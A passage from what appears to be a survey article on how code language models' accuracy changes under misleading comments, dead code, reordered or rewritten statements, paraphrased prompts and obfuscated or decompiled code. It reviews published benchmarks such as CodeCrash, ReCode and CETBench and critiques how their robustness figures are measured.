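The instruction made almost no difference when models answered directly. When they answered step by step, DeepSeek-V3 recovered about half of its loss and the other two models recovered much less. Results for false hints were similar, with direct-answer scores changing by less than 0.6 points.

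Asking a model to look for errors may work better than asking it to ignore text. In *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models programming problems with faulty premises, some of which contained false comments and hints like those in CodeCrash. On average, the models reported the fault in about 28% of cases unprompted and 65% when the prompt told them to check for errors. These figures include problems with deleted information, so they don't isolate the effect of comments. Li and colleagues also didn't test the instruction on sound problems, so some of the gain could come from models reporting more faults whether or not any exist.

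### Removing comments, and what it costs

For output prediction, deleting comments solves the problem completely, because a CodeCrash variant with false comments becomes identical to its baseline and the robustness drop is zero by construction. Deletion is also a useful test condition, since it shows how much a model gained from the original comments. But an ordinary parser keeps docstrings, because they are strings in the program, so a tool needs a separate rule to remove them. The parser also keeps print statements, because they run, and a tool can't delete them without changing what the program displays.

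In program repair, deleting comments also removes true information. To measure this, Vitale and colleagues trained versions of CodeT5+ and DeepSeek-Coder to fix Java methods with and without comments, then tested each version in both conditions. Fewer than 20% of the methods in their data had comments, and many of those were poor, so they used GPT-3.5 to write new ones. The new comments covered what each method does, how it works, why it exists, how to use it, and what must hold before or after it runs.

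Including comments in both training and testing raised the share of bugs fixed up to threefold compared with the other combinations. Including them only at test time also helped, and models trained with comments did no worse on methods that lacked them. Removing comments could therefore eliminate up to about two-thirds of the fixes.

That is probably close to an upper limit, because GPT-3.5 wrote the comments from the corrected method. A description of how the correct version works can contain the step that the buggy version lacks, and comments about how a method works influenced the models most. Vitale and colleagues chose this design to represent a project whose developers document their code properly. In a project with stale comments, some comments would describe behaviour that is no longer intended, and removing them would hurt the models less or might even help.

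## Dead code, reordered statements, rewritten loops and formatting

Deleting a comment never changes the steps a program takes, but rewriting a loop can. When accuracy falls after a structural change, the model may have relied on the program's familiar form, or the question may simply have become harder. Partial loop unrolling, which moves the last pass or two out of a loop, shows the problem:

```python
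def sum_list(numbers):
    total = 0
    size = len(numbers)
    i = 0
    while i < size - 1:
        total = total + numbers[i]
        i = i + 1
    if i < size:
        total = total + numbers[i]
        i = i + 1
    return total
```

On `[3, 9, 2]`, the original `for` version executes six statements. This one executes ten and tests a condition four times. The plain `while` version also needs ten statements and four tests, so unrolling adds three lines and a special case to read, but no further steps. Other changes affect the model's work in different ways:

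| Change | Length | Distance between related tokens | Familiarity | Steps to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | Longer | Grows across the insertion | Usually lower | A condition to rule out, at most |
| Reordered statements | Same | Grows or shrinks | Slightly lower | Same |
| Mirrored condition, `size > i` | Same | Almost the same | Often lower | Same |
| Swapped `if` and `else` | Slightly longer | Each branch moves relative to the condition | Lower | One negation |
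| `for` to `while` | Longer | The counter's update sits away from the loop's first line | Lower in Python | More |
| Partial unrolling | Longer | The last pass sits outside the loop | Much lower | About the same as `while` |
| Reformatting | Depends on the tokenizer | Small shifts | Depends on the style | Same |

### Output prediction after one rewrite

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, tested renaming and four structural rewrites separately. In the first version of the paper, they evaluated six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the output-prediction questions from LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval. The table averages the reported changes over the six models, in percentage points, with the range in brackets.

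| Rewrite | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|
| Variable renaming | −1.7 (−6 to +1) | −0.2 (−3 to +3) |
| Mirrored comparison | −1.7 (−6 to +1) | 0.0 (−2 to +2) |
| `for` to `while` | −2.8 (−5 to 0) | −1.5 (−4 to +1) |
| Partial unrolling | −3.8 (−8 to +1) | −1.7 (−5 to +2) |
| Swapped `if` and `else` | −4.2 (−7 to +1) | −2.8 (−8 to +1) |

The drops are small and roughly follow the amount of work each rewrite adds. Mirroring a comparison adds no work and causes the smallest drop, which is consistent with the small drop for rewritten conditions in CodeCrash. But differences in familiarity would produce much the same order, since few programmers write `if not n % 2 == 0`.

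The setup may hide some of the loss. Models were told when an answer was wrong and could try again, up to five rounds. Four of the six models could use this feedback, so a model that first answered a variant wrongly and then corrected itself still scored a success.

Small average drops can also hide many changed answers. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska measured the share of programs that each model got right in at least one version, original or altered. On LiveCodeBench, this share was 84.6% for SemCoder, a model trained to describe execution step by step, compared with 48.0% for the originals alone. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the figures were 93.1% and 62.0%. With only the original and renamed versions counted, SemCoder's share was 71.6%, yet its average score rose by only a point under renaming, so it must have failed on many renamed programs that it had originally got right.

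SemCoder ran at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from the output, so the altered text probably caused most of these changes. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because it comes from counting the best of several tries, and a more capable model benefits more from extra tries. The gains on CRUXEval were smaller, at 14.9 points for SemCoder and 13.6 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

A later version of the paper covers nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and reports drops of up to 70% for the best proprietary ones. After loop unrolling, every model keeps only 24% to 33% of its original LiveCodeBench score, whereas the first version found changes of −8 to +1 points for the same rewrite. Such a uniform loss suggests that programs with no loop to unroll were counted as failures, which would inflate the reported drops, but the paper doesn't report how many programs were eligible.

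### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also had experts read the explanations that accompanied correct answers on LiveCodeBench. In the first version, the experts judged the reasoning flawed in 61% of Llama 3.2's correct answers, about half of Mistral's and CodeGemma's, 42% of GraniteCode's, 16% of SemCoder's and 13% of Qwen2.5-Coder's. Llama 3.2 answered 41% of the questions correctly, but only about 16% with sound reasoning.

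Even these figures may overstate how often the models reason soundly. One example presented as sound reasoning involves a function that counts the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8. After being told that its first answer, 8, was wrong, Llama 3.2 correctly answered 7, but its explanation listed only six numbers, leaving out 3. In another example, GraniteCode had to say whether "a" is an acronym of "an" and "apple". It correctly switched from true to false after being told that it was wrong, but this feedback gave away the answer because there were only two options. Its explanation also claimed that the first letters spell "an", when they spell "aa".

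SemCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder had the soundest explanations and also gained most from having several versions of each LiveCodeBench program, so these results don't show that models that reason badly are the least stable. The expert check supports a narrower conclusion, that accuracy on the original programs overstates how often small models follow the code.

### Evidence of stability from a hidden operator

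A model can look stable because it ignores a change. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2023 hidden-operator test, because swapping the branches of an `if` statement also changes the correct operator for the blank. GraphCodeBERT chose the correct operator in 88.0% of the original programs and 68.3% of the swapped ones. Swapping the two sides of a comparison, so that `<` had to become `>`, lowered its accuracy from 95.3% to 92.1%, and it got both versions right for 90.7% of programs.

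These results are hard to explain by word frequency alone. In 1,000 simulations of the branch test, guessing operators by their frequency never scored above 38%. RoBERTa, a similar network trained on ordinary prose, got both versions right in only 1.9% of the branch swaps and 10.4% of the operand swaps.

The experiment also shows that branch swaps were harder than operand swaps because they require the network to relate the condition to code further away, while an operand swap changes little beyond the few tokens of the comparison. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GraphCodeBERT only ten tokens on each side of the blank, it got both versions right for 78.1% of operand swaps but only 31.4% of branch swaps. With the whole function visible, the branch-swap figure more than doubled.

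GraphCodeBERT also did better on conditions that appeared in its training data. It got both versions of a branch-swap program right 84.9% of the time when the data contained both forms of the condition, and 53.1% of the time when it contained neither, which was the case for 55% of the programs. Moving the condition into a separate Boolean variable lowered accuracy by about 11 points even before the branches were swapped. The model had evidently learned something about how conditions and branches fit together, but applied it less reliably to unfamiliar code.

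### Finding the same fault twice

In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability of Large Language Models*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) report much larger losses. They took 637 Python and 670 Java programs of at least 50 lines, each with a description of what it should do, and inserted a one-line fault, such as a swapped operator or an early `return`. They asked ten models to identify the faulty line. When a model succeeded, they altered the program without changing its behaviour and asked again. In 78% of these retests, the model missed the fault it had found before.

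| Change | Share of located faults then missed | Does it move the faulty line? |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 71% | Not in itself |
| Misleading comments | 74% | Often |
| Dead code | 80% | Often |
| Reordered functions, Java only | 83% | Often |

In one program that simulated a self-driving car, the fault was in the line that updated the car's vertical position. The researchers added an unreachable block with a function for checking sensor values, and the model identified a logging call inside that block as the fault. This is good evidence of a real error by the model, because code that never runs can't cause the fault.

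The 78% is much weaker evidence. Like an attack success rate, it covers only programs on which the model had first succeeded, and some of those successes were probably lucky. If a model has a chance $p_i$ of finding the fault in program $i$ on any attempt, the expected share of its successes that it repeats, with no real effect from the change, is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

A model with a 30% chance of finding the fault in any program would miss 70% of its earlier successes when retested on unchanged programs, while a model that always finds the fault in the same 30% of programs would miss none. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 4% to 83% depending on the model, language and type of fault, and was often below 40%, so chance alone could cause many misses. Retesting the unaltered faulty programs would have measured this effect, but Haroon and colleagues describe no such retest.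 If a model gives the same output on every run, a tester could measure the effect with a trivial edit, such as adding one blank line.

Their results for repeated changes are more informative, because they all start from the same set of successes. Models found 42.9% of the Python faults again after one alteration and 29.3% after eight. In Java, the share fell from 15.8% to 8.6%. More alterations therefore lower accuracy, but in Python the first coincided with a loss of 57 points and the next seven with a further loss of about 14. Retesting may account for much of the first loss, or any small change may be enough to make these models miss faults.

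The position of the fault also made a large difference. Of the faults that models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last. Haroon and colleagues suggest that models lose track of context later in a file. Another possible cause is the scoring, which compares line numbers. If models had to count the lines themselves, they could identify the right statement deep in a 250-line program and still report the wrong number. Dead code and comments would make this worse by moving the fault.

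Fault position also complicates the result for reordered functions, because most successes involve faults near the top, and shuffling tends to move those faults down to where models do worse. The 83% loss is also no higher than the Java average, which was 84% after a single alteration of any type. A cleaner test would leave the faulty function in place and shuffle the others.

### Judging whether two programs are equivalent

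In the equivalence task, a model takes two programs and predicts whether they always give the same output. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, built the CETBench benchmark for this task. They applied one to five changes to pairs of Python contest solutions, choosing from seven types that include loop conversion, branch swapping, statement reordering and renaming. They ran the contest's tests to confirm that the behaviour-preserving changes had not altered any results.

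In the paper, these changes had little effect on most models. The figures are the share of equivalent pairs each model judged correctly when it answered directly, before and after the rewrites.

| Model | Two copies of one program | Two different solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 99.0% → 98.0% | 78.7% → 76.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% → 98.0% | 90.3% → 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 100% → 99.5% | 99.9% → 99.9% |
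| GPT-4o | 100% → 97.0% | 73.0% → 71.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 100% → 98.5% | 71.8% → 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% → 90.5% | 57.1% → 54.8% |

The largest drop is 9.5 points, for GPT-5.1 on pairs that began as identical copies. Step-by-step reasoning didn't always help, since it increased Qwen2.5-Coder's drop on such pairs from 1 point to about 13. There were only eight test problems, so a few unusual programs could affect all of these figures.

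The sharp drops in CETBench come from edits that do change behaviour. When Oza and colleagues broke one of two identical programs, Qwen2.5-Coder detected the change in only 30.5% of cases and DeepSeek-Coder in none. DeepSeek-Coder answered "equivalent" to nearly everything, which is why it looks almost perfectly robust in the table. Behaviour-preserving changes alone can't distinguish such a model from one that can judge equivalence, so tests should also include changes that alter the right answer.

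### Formatting and whitespace

Reformatting changes neither the syntax tree nor the steps a program takes, so it should be the easiest change for a model to ignore. But it does change the tokens, and irregular spacing may split a line into more tokens or less common ones.

There is little direct evidence on how formatting affects code models. Haroon and colleagues list formatting among the changes that preserve behaviour but do not report a separate result for it. CodeCrash uses reprinted code as its baseline, so its comparisons do not measure the effect of layout.

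CETBench tests formatting changes only indirectly. Its tool rewrites a program through the syntax tree and prints it again, which also standardizes the layout. In the paper's example, a one-line `if` statement comes out on two lines. GPT-4o still recognized 97% of the pairs that began as identical copies, so the new layout and the other changes together lowered its score by about 3 points. This suggests that ordinary reformatting does little harm in that task, but the result doesn't cover deliberately strange spacing or other tasks.

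A direct test would involve formatting each program in two or three styles while keeping the comments and multi-line strings unchanged. In fault localization, the model should have to identify the faulty statement rather than its line number, because adding a blank line changes the line number of every statement below it.

### Separating brittleness from added difficulty

A length-matched control compares a variant with another version that is equally long but lacks the feature under test. Shen and colleagues' use of equally long dead code in their test of external function names is an example. For dead code itself, a tester could add each of these to `sum_list` just before the loop:

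| Version | Added text | What a drop from the row above indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | |
| Neutral comment | A true but irrelevant comment with as many tokens as the branch below | Extra length |
| Inert branch | `if size < 0: spare = 100` | Extra code to rule out |
| Decoy branch | `if size < 0: total = 100` | Misdirection |

The last two versions differ in only one name. A model that treats the decoy branch as live will answer 114 on `[3, 9, 2]`, so a wrong answer shows whether the model made that mistake.

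Loop rewrites need a control for the number of steps as well as for length. The tester can run every program, count the statements it executes, and use the unaltered programs to estimate how accuracy depends on length $\ell$ and steps $s$. If $\hat a(\ell,s)$ is the estimated accuracy, and $\ell'_i$ and $s'_i$ describe the variant of program $i$, the part of the robustness drop $D$ that difficulty doesn't explain is

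$$D_{\text{excess}}=D-\frac{100}{N}\sum_i\left[\hat a(\ell_i,s_i)-\hat a(\ell'_i,s'_i)\right]$$

Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% on the original programs, 78% after their loops are unrolled, and 82% on unaltered programs with the same length and step count as the unrolled ones. Added difficulty then accounts for 8 of the 12 points lost, and only the other 4 suggest brittleness. The estimate is rough, because long programs differ from short ones in more than length.

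The original `sum_list` executes ten statements on a list of seven numbers, as many as the unrolled version does on three. If a model handles the longer list well but fails on the unrolled loop, the number of statements executed is unlikely to be the reason. The longer list requires more additions, so the numbers should be small enough that arithmetic errors are rare.

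## Altered prompts and partial code in code generation

In most of the tests so far, a model answered a question about a finished program. A code generator receives a description, a function name or the start of a function, and writes the rest. The tester alters this prompt and runs the problem's test cases on the model's code. Comparing the programs' text isn't enough, because two prompts can lead to very different programs that are both correct.

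It is also harder to tell whether a prompt has kept its meaning, because a description can't be run. Half a function can't be run either, but two unfinished functions can be treated as equivalent if adding the same continuation to both, with variables renamed to match, always gives programs that behave the same. Some transformations that are safe for whole programs break this rule. For example, if a tool turns the `for` loop in `sum_list` into a `while` loop and the prompt stops inside the loop, the model has to write `i = i + 1` itself, which the original didn't require.

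### ReCode and its worst-case score

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a broad benchmark of altered prompts from HumanEval and MBPP, a larger set of basic Python problems. It uses four kinds of change. Docstrings received typos, random capitals, synonyms, changes of tense, and back-translation (into German and back). Function names received typos, synonyms or a different naming convention. Syntax and format changes were made to prompts that also contained the first half of a correct solution. Syntax changes to this half included dead code, loop conversion and renamed variables, while format changes included blank lines and tabs in place of spaces. None of the changes used the model's responses, so the test is random, although its score measures worst-case performance.

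For each transformation, ReCode makes $s$ variants of a prompt and has the model write $n$ programs for each variant. Let $r$ be the number of attempts $i$ for which the $i$-th program is correct on all $s$ variants. The score, called Robust Pass, is the average over problems of

$$1-\binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is pass@k with a stricter definition of success. Here is one problem with three variants and four attempts:

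| Attempt | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C | Correct on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| 2 | pass | fail | pass | no |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| 4 | fail | pass | fail | no |

The model passes 75% of the time on each variant, but $r=2$, so Robust Pass is 2/4, or 50%, for $k=1$. For $k=2$ it is $1-1/6$, or 83%.

A weakness of the score is that it depends on an arbitrary pairing, since attempt 2 on variant A has no connection with attempt 2 on variant B. In the example, the score for $k=1$ would be 75% if all three failures fell in the same row and 25% if they fell in three different rows. Averaging over every possible pairing gives a steadier estimate of $0.75^3$, or 42%. ReCode's main results avoid the problem because the model makes one attempt per prompt with no random sampling.

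Wang and colleagues tested nine open models with 1 to 16 billion parameters from the CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J families. The table gives results for the most accurate one, a CodeGen model with 16 billion parameters and extra training on Python. A problem counts in the "all variants" columns only if the model solves every variant from every transformation in that row. The number of variants is approximate, counting five for each random transformation and one for each fixed transformation.

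| Part altered | Variants per problem | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, all variants | MBPP, original | MBPP, all variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 38 | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| Function name | 26 | 30.5% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
| Code syntax | 22 | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| Code format | 10 | 54.9% | 35.4% | 57.1% | 40.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that code generators are most sensitive to syntax changes, but for this model nearly all of the effect comes from dead code. Inserting dead code lowered its HumanEval score from 54.9% to 15.9%, while each of the other five syntax changes left it between 47.0% and 53.7%.

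One failure suggests why dead code is so harmful here. The model had to complete a function that converts a number to another base, and the prompt stopped just after `while x > 0:`. The tool added a loop that runs zero times and contains `return ret`. The model wrote only an empty line, probably because a function that ends in `return ret` looks finished. The resulting function never stops when given a positive number. A model answering questions about a finished program can't make this mistake, so the large drop in ReCode doesn't conflict with the smaller ones in output prediction.

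Rewording also turns some failures into successes. Across all the docstring variants, the CodeGen model's result changed on 35% of HumanEval problems. About half of these changes were gains, where the model failed on the original prompt but solved at least one variant, though with 38 variants some of the gains come simply from extra tries. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) uses this sensitivity to develop rules for rewriting prompts that models get wrong.

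### One rewording at a time

ReCode's scores measure how often a model still writes correct code under dozens of changes, many of them typos. *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques* (Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues, 2023) tested something a programmer is more likely to want to know, which is what happens when the same function is described in other words. The study used GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool that then ran on Codex. The researchers took 892 Java methods from public projects, deleted the bodies, and used the first sentence of each method's documentation as the description. Four of them then wrote a paraphrase of each sentence. Among the paraphrases that led Copilot to generate different code, half changed more than 70% of the words.

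Copilot wrote different code for 408 of the 892 methods (46%) when the description was paraphrased. Its code passed the tests for 112 methods with the original descriptions and 122 with the paraphrases, a robustness drop of about −1 point. But only 98 methods passed with both descriptions, so for 38 of the 136 methods that Copilot could write correctly, success depended on the wording.

The 46% counts any difference in the text, and some of those differences don't affect behaviour. In one case, Copilot left out a redundant check that the original developer had included. Mastropaolo and colleagues also ran each description only once, so they couldn't measure how often Copilot's answer changes when the description stays the same. The researchers who wrote the paraphrases had looked at the code, which may have helped them write clearer descriptions than the originals. The result is good evidence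 that wording affected which problems Copilot solved, but not that a reworded prompt is usually worse.

### Rewritten formulas

It can be hard to tell whether two descriptions in ordinary language mean the same thing. Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation*, largely avoided this problem by altering only the mathematical formulas in a prompt. Their rules include changes such as adding the same term to both sides of an equation, and applying more of them makes the formula longer. Multiplying both sides by an input preserves the meaning only if the input can't be zero, and at least one prompt states that none of its inputs is zero.

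Sarker and colleagues asked models for C programs and compared each program with a correct one on 100 random inputs. Their score is the share of variants for which the outputs matched, so it measures average-case robustness. In one example, a prompt asked for numbers $x$ that satisfy $x=a^b$, and GPT-4o computed the power correctly. When the formula became $x+b=a^b+b$, GPT-4o set $x$ to the whole right side, $a^b+b$, and ignored the extra $b$ on the left.

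On the first 33 prompts, GPT-4o scored 83.9% on average, or 87.4% when asked to work step by step. Every model did worse as the number of rewrites grew. The kind of task mattered more than whether the prompt asked for step-by-step work. Averaged over eight combinations of model and prompting method, the score was 83.8% when the program only had to evaluate the formula and 42.9% when the model had to solve or integrate it first. This partly reflects added difficulty, since a longer equation takes more algebra to solve. Some failures had little to do with formulas. CodeLlama wrote about 600 programs that never read their input, and any program that didn't compile counted as wrong.

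Sarker and colleagues also chose the rewrites that had lowered GPT-3.5's scores the most. On the prompts that required reasoning, these reduced GPT-3.5's average score to 14.6%, compared with 36.1% for randomly chosen rewrites. The newer reasoning model o4-mini lost only about 2 points to the same kind of attack, but the researchers had chosen the rewrites for their effect on GPT-3.5. Simplifying the formulas before sending the prompt raised the average score on rewritten formulas from 54.1% to 74.4%, mostly by undoing the rewrites.

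Other recent tests use older models or different tasks. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, look for the smallest change in a task description that makes the output wrong, and rank models by how large that change is. Their four models include Codex and Llama 2, so the ranking is of little use for judging current systems. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) applies ReCode's score to a system that translates C programs into Rust.

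### Continuing a bad start

When a prompt includes partial code, a model could imitate the code's poor quality even if it understood every line, so a poor continuation doesn't show that the model misread the code. Models learn to predict what comes next, and in public code, careless code probably tends to be followed by more careless code. The most likely continuation of a badly written prompt may therefore be worse than the best code the model can write.

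Two failures on what appears to be the same HumanEval problem show the difference between misunderstanding a prompt and copying its errors. The function should return the part of a number after the decimal point, which is `number - int(number)`. Given a docstring with typos, the CodeGen model tested in ReCode wrote `int(number) + (number - int(number))`, which returns the original number, so it had apparently misunderstood the task. *Brittlebench* (2026) instead split words with stray spaces, and a model wrote `numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. The formula is right, but the code can't run because the model copied the broken spelling. *Brittlebench* reports that word-level changes like this one made HumanEval scores collapse almost completely. ReCode excluded program names from its docstring typos, so such copying affects its scores less.

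Pass rates alone can't distinguish between these two failures. Similarly, *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) notes that when a model reasons before writing code, its final score doesn't show whether the trouble began early in the reasoning or built up gradually.

Completing code sometimes requires imitating it. If the supplied half of a Python function uses tabs, a model that continues the same block with spaces produces a program that won't run. Following a project's naming style is usually right too, even when the names are ugly. Tests of the finished code show only whether bad names led to wrong code, not whether the model copied a bad style or cleaned it up. In ReCode, replacing one variable's name with random strings lowered the large CodeGen model's HumanEval score from 54.9% to 47.0%, and InCoder-6B's from 32.3% to 15.2%. To measure imitation of style, a tester would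 also have to record how the model names its own new variables. Face/Off's completion task comes closer to showing imitation, because there a model wrote the code that a misleading function name suggested.

Bugs are a harder case. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) studies prompts whose partial code contains a potential bug, which is an edit that makes the usual ending wrong but doesn't rule out a correct program:

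```python
def sum_list(numbers):
    """Return the sum of the numbers."""
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total = total - n
```

The obvious ending, `return total`, gives −14 on `[3, 9, 2]`. A model could still satisfy the description by correcting for the minus sign with `return -total`. The 2023 paper found that the code models of the time could not handle such prompts. The Codex paper reported in 2021 that Codex wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs than after correct ones, even when the prompt included an instruction to write correct code.

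A model can also reproduce a bug from memory. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tests completion on code with a history of bugs, where the training data may contain both the faulty version and the fix. Newly invented bugs are therefore better for studying imitation.

To find out whether a model missed a bug or noticed it and continued it anyway, a tester can give it the same partial code in three separate prompts. The tester asks only for a completion in the first, asks what the existing lines do in the second, and asks for a completion with permission to correct earlier lines in the third. If the model describes the minus sign correctly and fixes it when allowed to, but writes `return total` in the plain completion, it probably understood the code and imitated it. If it describes the loop as adding up the numbers, it misread the code.

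### Does the paraphrase mean the same?

The weakest point of most of these tests is the claim that the altered description still specifies the same program. In one ReCode example, the task is to find all words in a string that are at least four characters long. Synonym substitution changes this to finding words "which equal at least 4 character long in a chain". A programmer might guess what this means, but it no longer describes the same task.

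Wang and colleagues had five Python programmers rate 150 pairs of original and altered prompts. For 90% of the pairs, at least three of the five judged that the meaning was exactly preserved. The remaining 10% matter more under a worst-case score, which counts a problem as failed if the model fails on any variant. If one variant in ten has changed its meaning, independently of the others, about 41% of problems will have at least one such variant among five, and about 98% will have one among 38. Not every slight change in meaning causes a failure, and many ReCode prompts include example inputs and outputs from which a model can infer the intended meaning, but some of the measured loss must come from faulty prompts.

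Mastropaolo and colleagues checked automatic paraphrases more strictly. Two researchers judged each one independently, and a third settled disagreements, which arose in 12% to 17% of cases. A neural paraphraser preserved the meaning of 75% of the descriptions. Translating into French and back preserved the meaning of 77%, changed it for 12%, and produced no usable paraphrase for the rest. The researchers discarded every paraphrase that failed the check, as anyone running a worst-case test should.

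Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for this work. ReCode used a language model to compare texts on a scale where 1 means identical. Synonym substitution in docstrings scored 0.84 to 0.88 on average, even though it produced the example above. Changing the capitalization of the function name `intersperse` scored 0.21, even though it preserves the meaning.

A more direct check is to give the altered description to a programmer who hasn't seen the original and ask for the expected output on several of the problem's test inputs. If the answers differ from the recorded ones, the variant is unfair. The check should also include some original descriptions, because these can be unclear too. One MBPP problem asks whether numbers "are different from each other are not". InCoder solved it with that wording but failed after back-translation made the wording clearer.

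Testers can't rely on a model's output to reveal that a description has been garbled. In the faulty-premise tests by Li and colleagues, o4-mini's responses pointed out the fault unprompted in only 12% of cases. If a model writes code for a garbled description without mentioning the problem, the code will fail the tests, and the failure will look like brittleness.

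## Obfuscated, minified and decompiled code

Researchers made the variants in the earlier sections to test models, but everyday software tools also transform code on a large scale. *JsDeObsBench* (Chen, Jin and Lin, 2025) cites a finding that over 40% of the JavaScript on online platforms is minified or obfuscated. People who examine such code for malware or security flaws rarely have the original, so they need a model that works on the transformed code.

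A minifier shortens names and strips layout so that a script downloads faster. An obfuscator deliberately makes code hard to understand, often by hiding strings and control flow as well as names. ProGuard, DashO and Dotfuscator are common obfuscators, according to *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026). A decompiler tries to turn compiled machine code back into source code.

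### One function in three forms

In JavaScript, a minifier could reduce `sum_list` to one line:

```javascript
function s(n){let t=0;for(let r=0;r<n.length;r++)t+=n[r];return t}
```

The steps are the same as before. The word `length` survives because JavaScript itself defines it.

An obfuscator could produce this:

```javascript
const _0x4f = ["bGVuZ3Ro"];
function _0x2b(_0x1c) {
  let _0x3d = 0, _0x5e = 0, _0x6a = 2;
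  while (true) {
    switch (_0x6a) {
      case 0: return _0x3d;
      case 1: _0x3d += _0x1c[_0x5e]; _0x5e++; _0x6a = 2; break;
      case 2: _0x6a = _0x5e < _0x1c[atob(_0x4f[0])] ? 1 : 0; break;
    }
  }
}
```

The string table at the top holds an encoded `length`, which `atob` decodes at runtime. Control-flow flattening has replaced the loop with numbered cases, and `_0x6a` determines which case comes next. Given `[3, 9, 2]`, the function enters case 2 four times and case 1 three times, then returns 14 from case 0. Obfuscators can also disguise arithmetic. *Large Language Models for Code Analysis* (2023) describes expressions that mix arithmetic with bitwise operations. One such expression replaces `x + y` with `(x ^ y) + 2 * (x & y)`.

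A C version of the function needs a second parameter for the size, because a C array doesn't store its own length. After compilation, a decompiler might recover this:

```c
int FUN_00101139(long param_1, int param_2)
{
  int iVar1 = 0;
  int iVar2 = 0;
  while (iVar2 < param_2) {
    iVar1 = iVar1 + *(int *)(param_1 + (long)iVar2 * 4);
    iVar2 = iVar2 + 1;
  }
  return iVar1;
}
```

The function's name is now a memory address, and the array is a plain number to which the code adds four bytes per element. *ExeBench-FHD* (2026) notes that compilation removes or transforms names, data types, comments and macros, among other things, and that heavier optimization makes the result harder to understand.

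Minified and obfuscated programs are variants in the usual sense, provided the tool works correctly. A decompiler is meant to produce an equivalent program, but its output may not be equivalent and may not compile.

### Four tasks and how to score them

| Task | Common score | A wrong answer that can still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the code | A language model rates similarity to a reference description | The right topic with a wrong detail |
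| Recover names | Match with the original names, or the share that look meaningful | `find_max` for a function that adds |
| Restore readable source | Shorter code, or similarity to the original text | Clean code with one changed operator |
| Produce working source | It compiles and passes tests | Code that fails on inputs outside the tests |

Name recovery, which is also a training task for code models, is hard to score. Exact matching rejects `sum` when the original name was `total`, although either name would help a reader. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) instead measures the share of meaningful identifiers and penalizes single-letter names and long names without vowels. This measure doesn't need the original names, but it can't detect names that misdescribe the code.

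The same paper checks behavior by comparing the number of test cases that KLEE generates for the original and restored programs. KLEE explores the different paths through a program. Equal counts are weak evidence of equal behavior, because a change such as turning the plus sign in `sum_list` into a minus alters the result but not the paths.

Scores based on compiling and running code also need careful reading, because papers measure them differently. *ALT4Decompile* (2025) separately reports the share of functions that compile, the share that pass every test, and the average share of tests passed. If one function passes all ten of its tests and another passes nine of ten, 50% of the functions pass every test, but the average share of tests passed is 95%. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) defines code as recompilable if a standard compiler accepts it without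 manual repair. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) lets a language model repair the code for up to 50 rounds, so its compilation rates aren't comparable with those from a single attempt.

### Lost names, dead code and encrypted values

In *The Code Barrier*, Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on solutions to 250 Java programming problems. They removed the comments, then used an obfuscation tool to make three versions of each program. One had uninformative variable names, one had added dead code, and one had encrypted numbers and strings that the program decrypted as it ran. Two language models compared each tested model's description of the code with a reference, and a description counted as accurate only if both scored it at least 0.5 out of 1.

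Removing names lowered accuracy by 18.6 points on average, about three times as much as adding dead code, which lowered it by about 6. Encrypting values lowered it by about 21 points, but this drop is harder to attribute to either lost information or extra code, because encryption hides informative values and adds decryption code to follow. GPT-4o lost only 7.3 points when names were removed but 19.9 when values were encrypted, which left it at 58.8%.

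The paper is inconsistent about which model wrote the descriptions. According to the methods section, each model restored the code and GPT-4o then described the result, but according to the results section, each model wrote its own descriptions. If the methods section is right, the scores for obfuscated code partly measure how well GPT-4o could understand code restored by another model.

Nikiema and colleagues also compiled the restored programs and ran them on the problems' test inputs. Renamed programs were the easiest to restore, with the best models passing about 90% of the tests. But a model could pass every test by returning the renamed program unchanged, since renaming doesn't change its behavior. On programs with dead code, several models' output compiled in 60–70% of cases but passed the tests in only 40–50%, which shows the risk of rewriting more clearly.

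*When Names Disappear*, the study by Le and colleagues described earlier, also tested models on code with names borrowed from an unrelated field. Guzmán Lorenzo's paper misattributes this test to *The Code Barrier*. The study's averages hide large differences between models. On contest code, the borrowed names lowered GPT-4o's output-prediction accuracy from 82.9% to 72.1% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 80.2% to 63.9%. Plain placeholders lowered them to 75.5% and 65.3%, so most of the drop probably came from losing the original names. DeepSeek V3 lost less than a point in either case.

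### JavaScript and control flow

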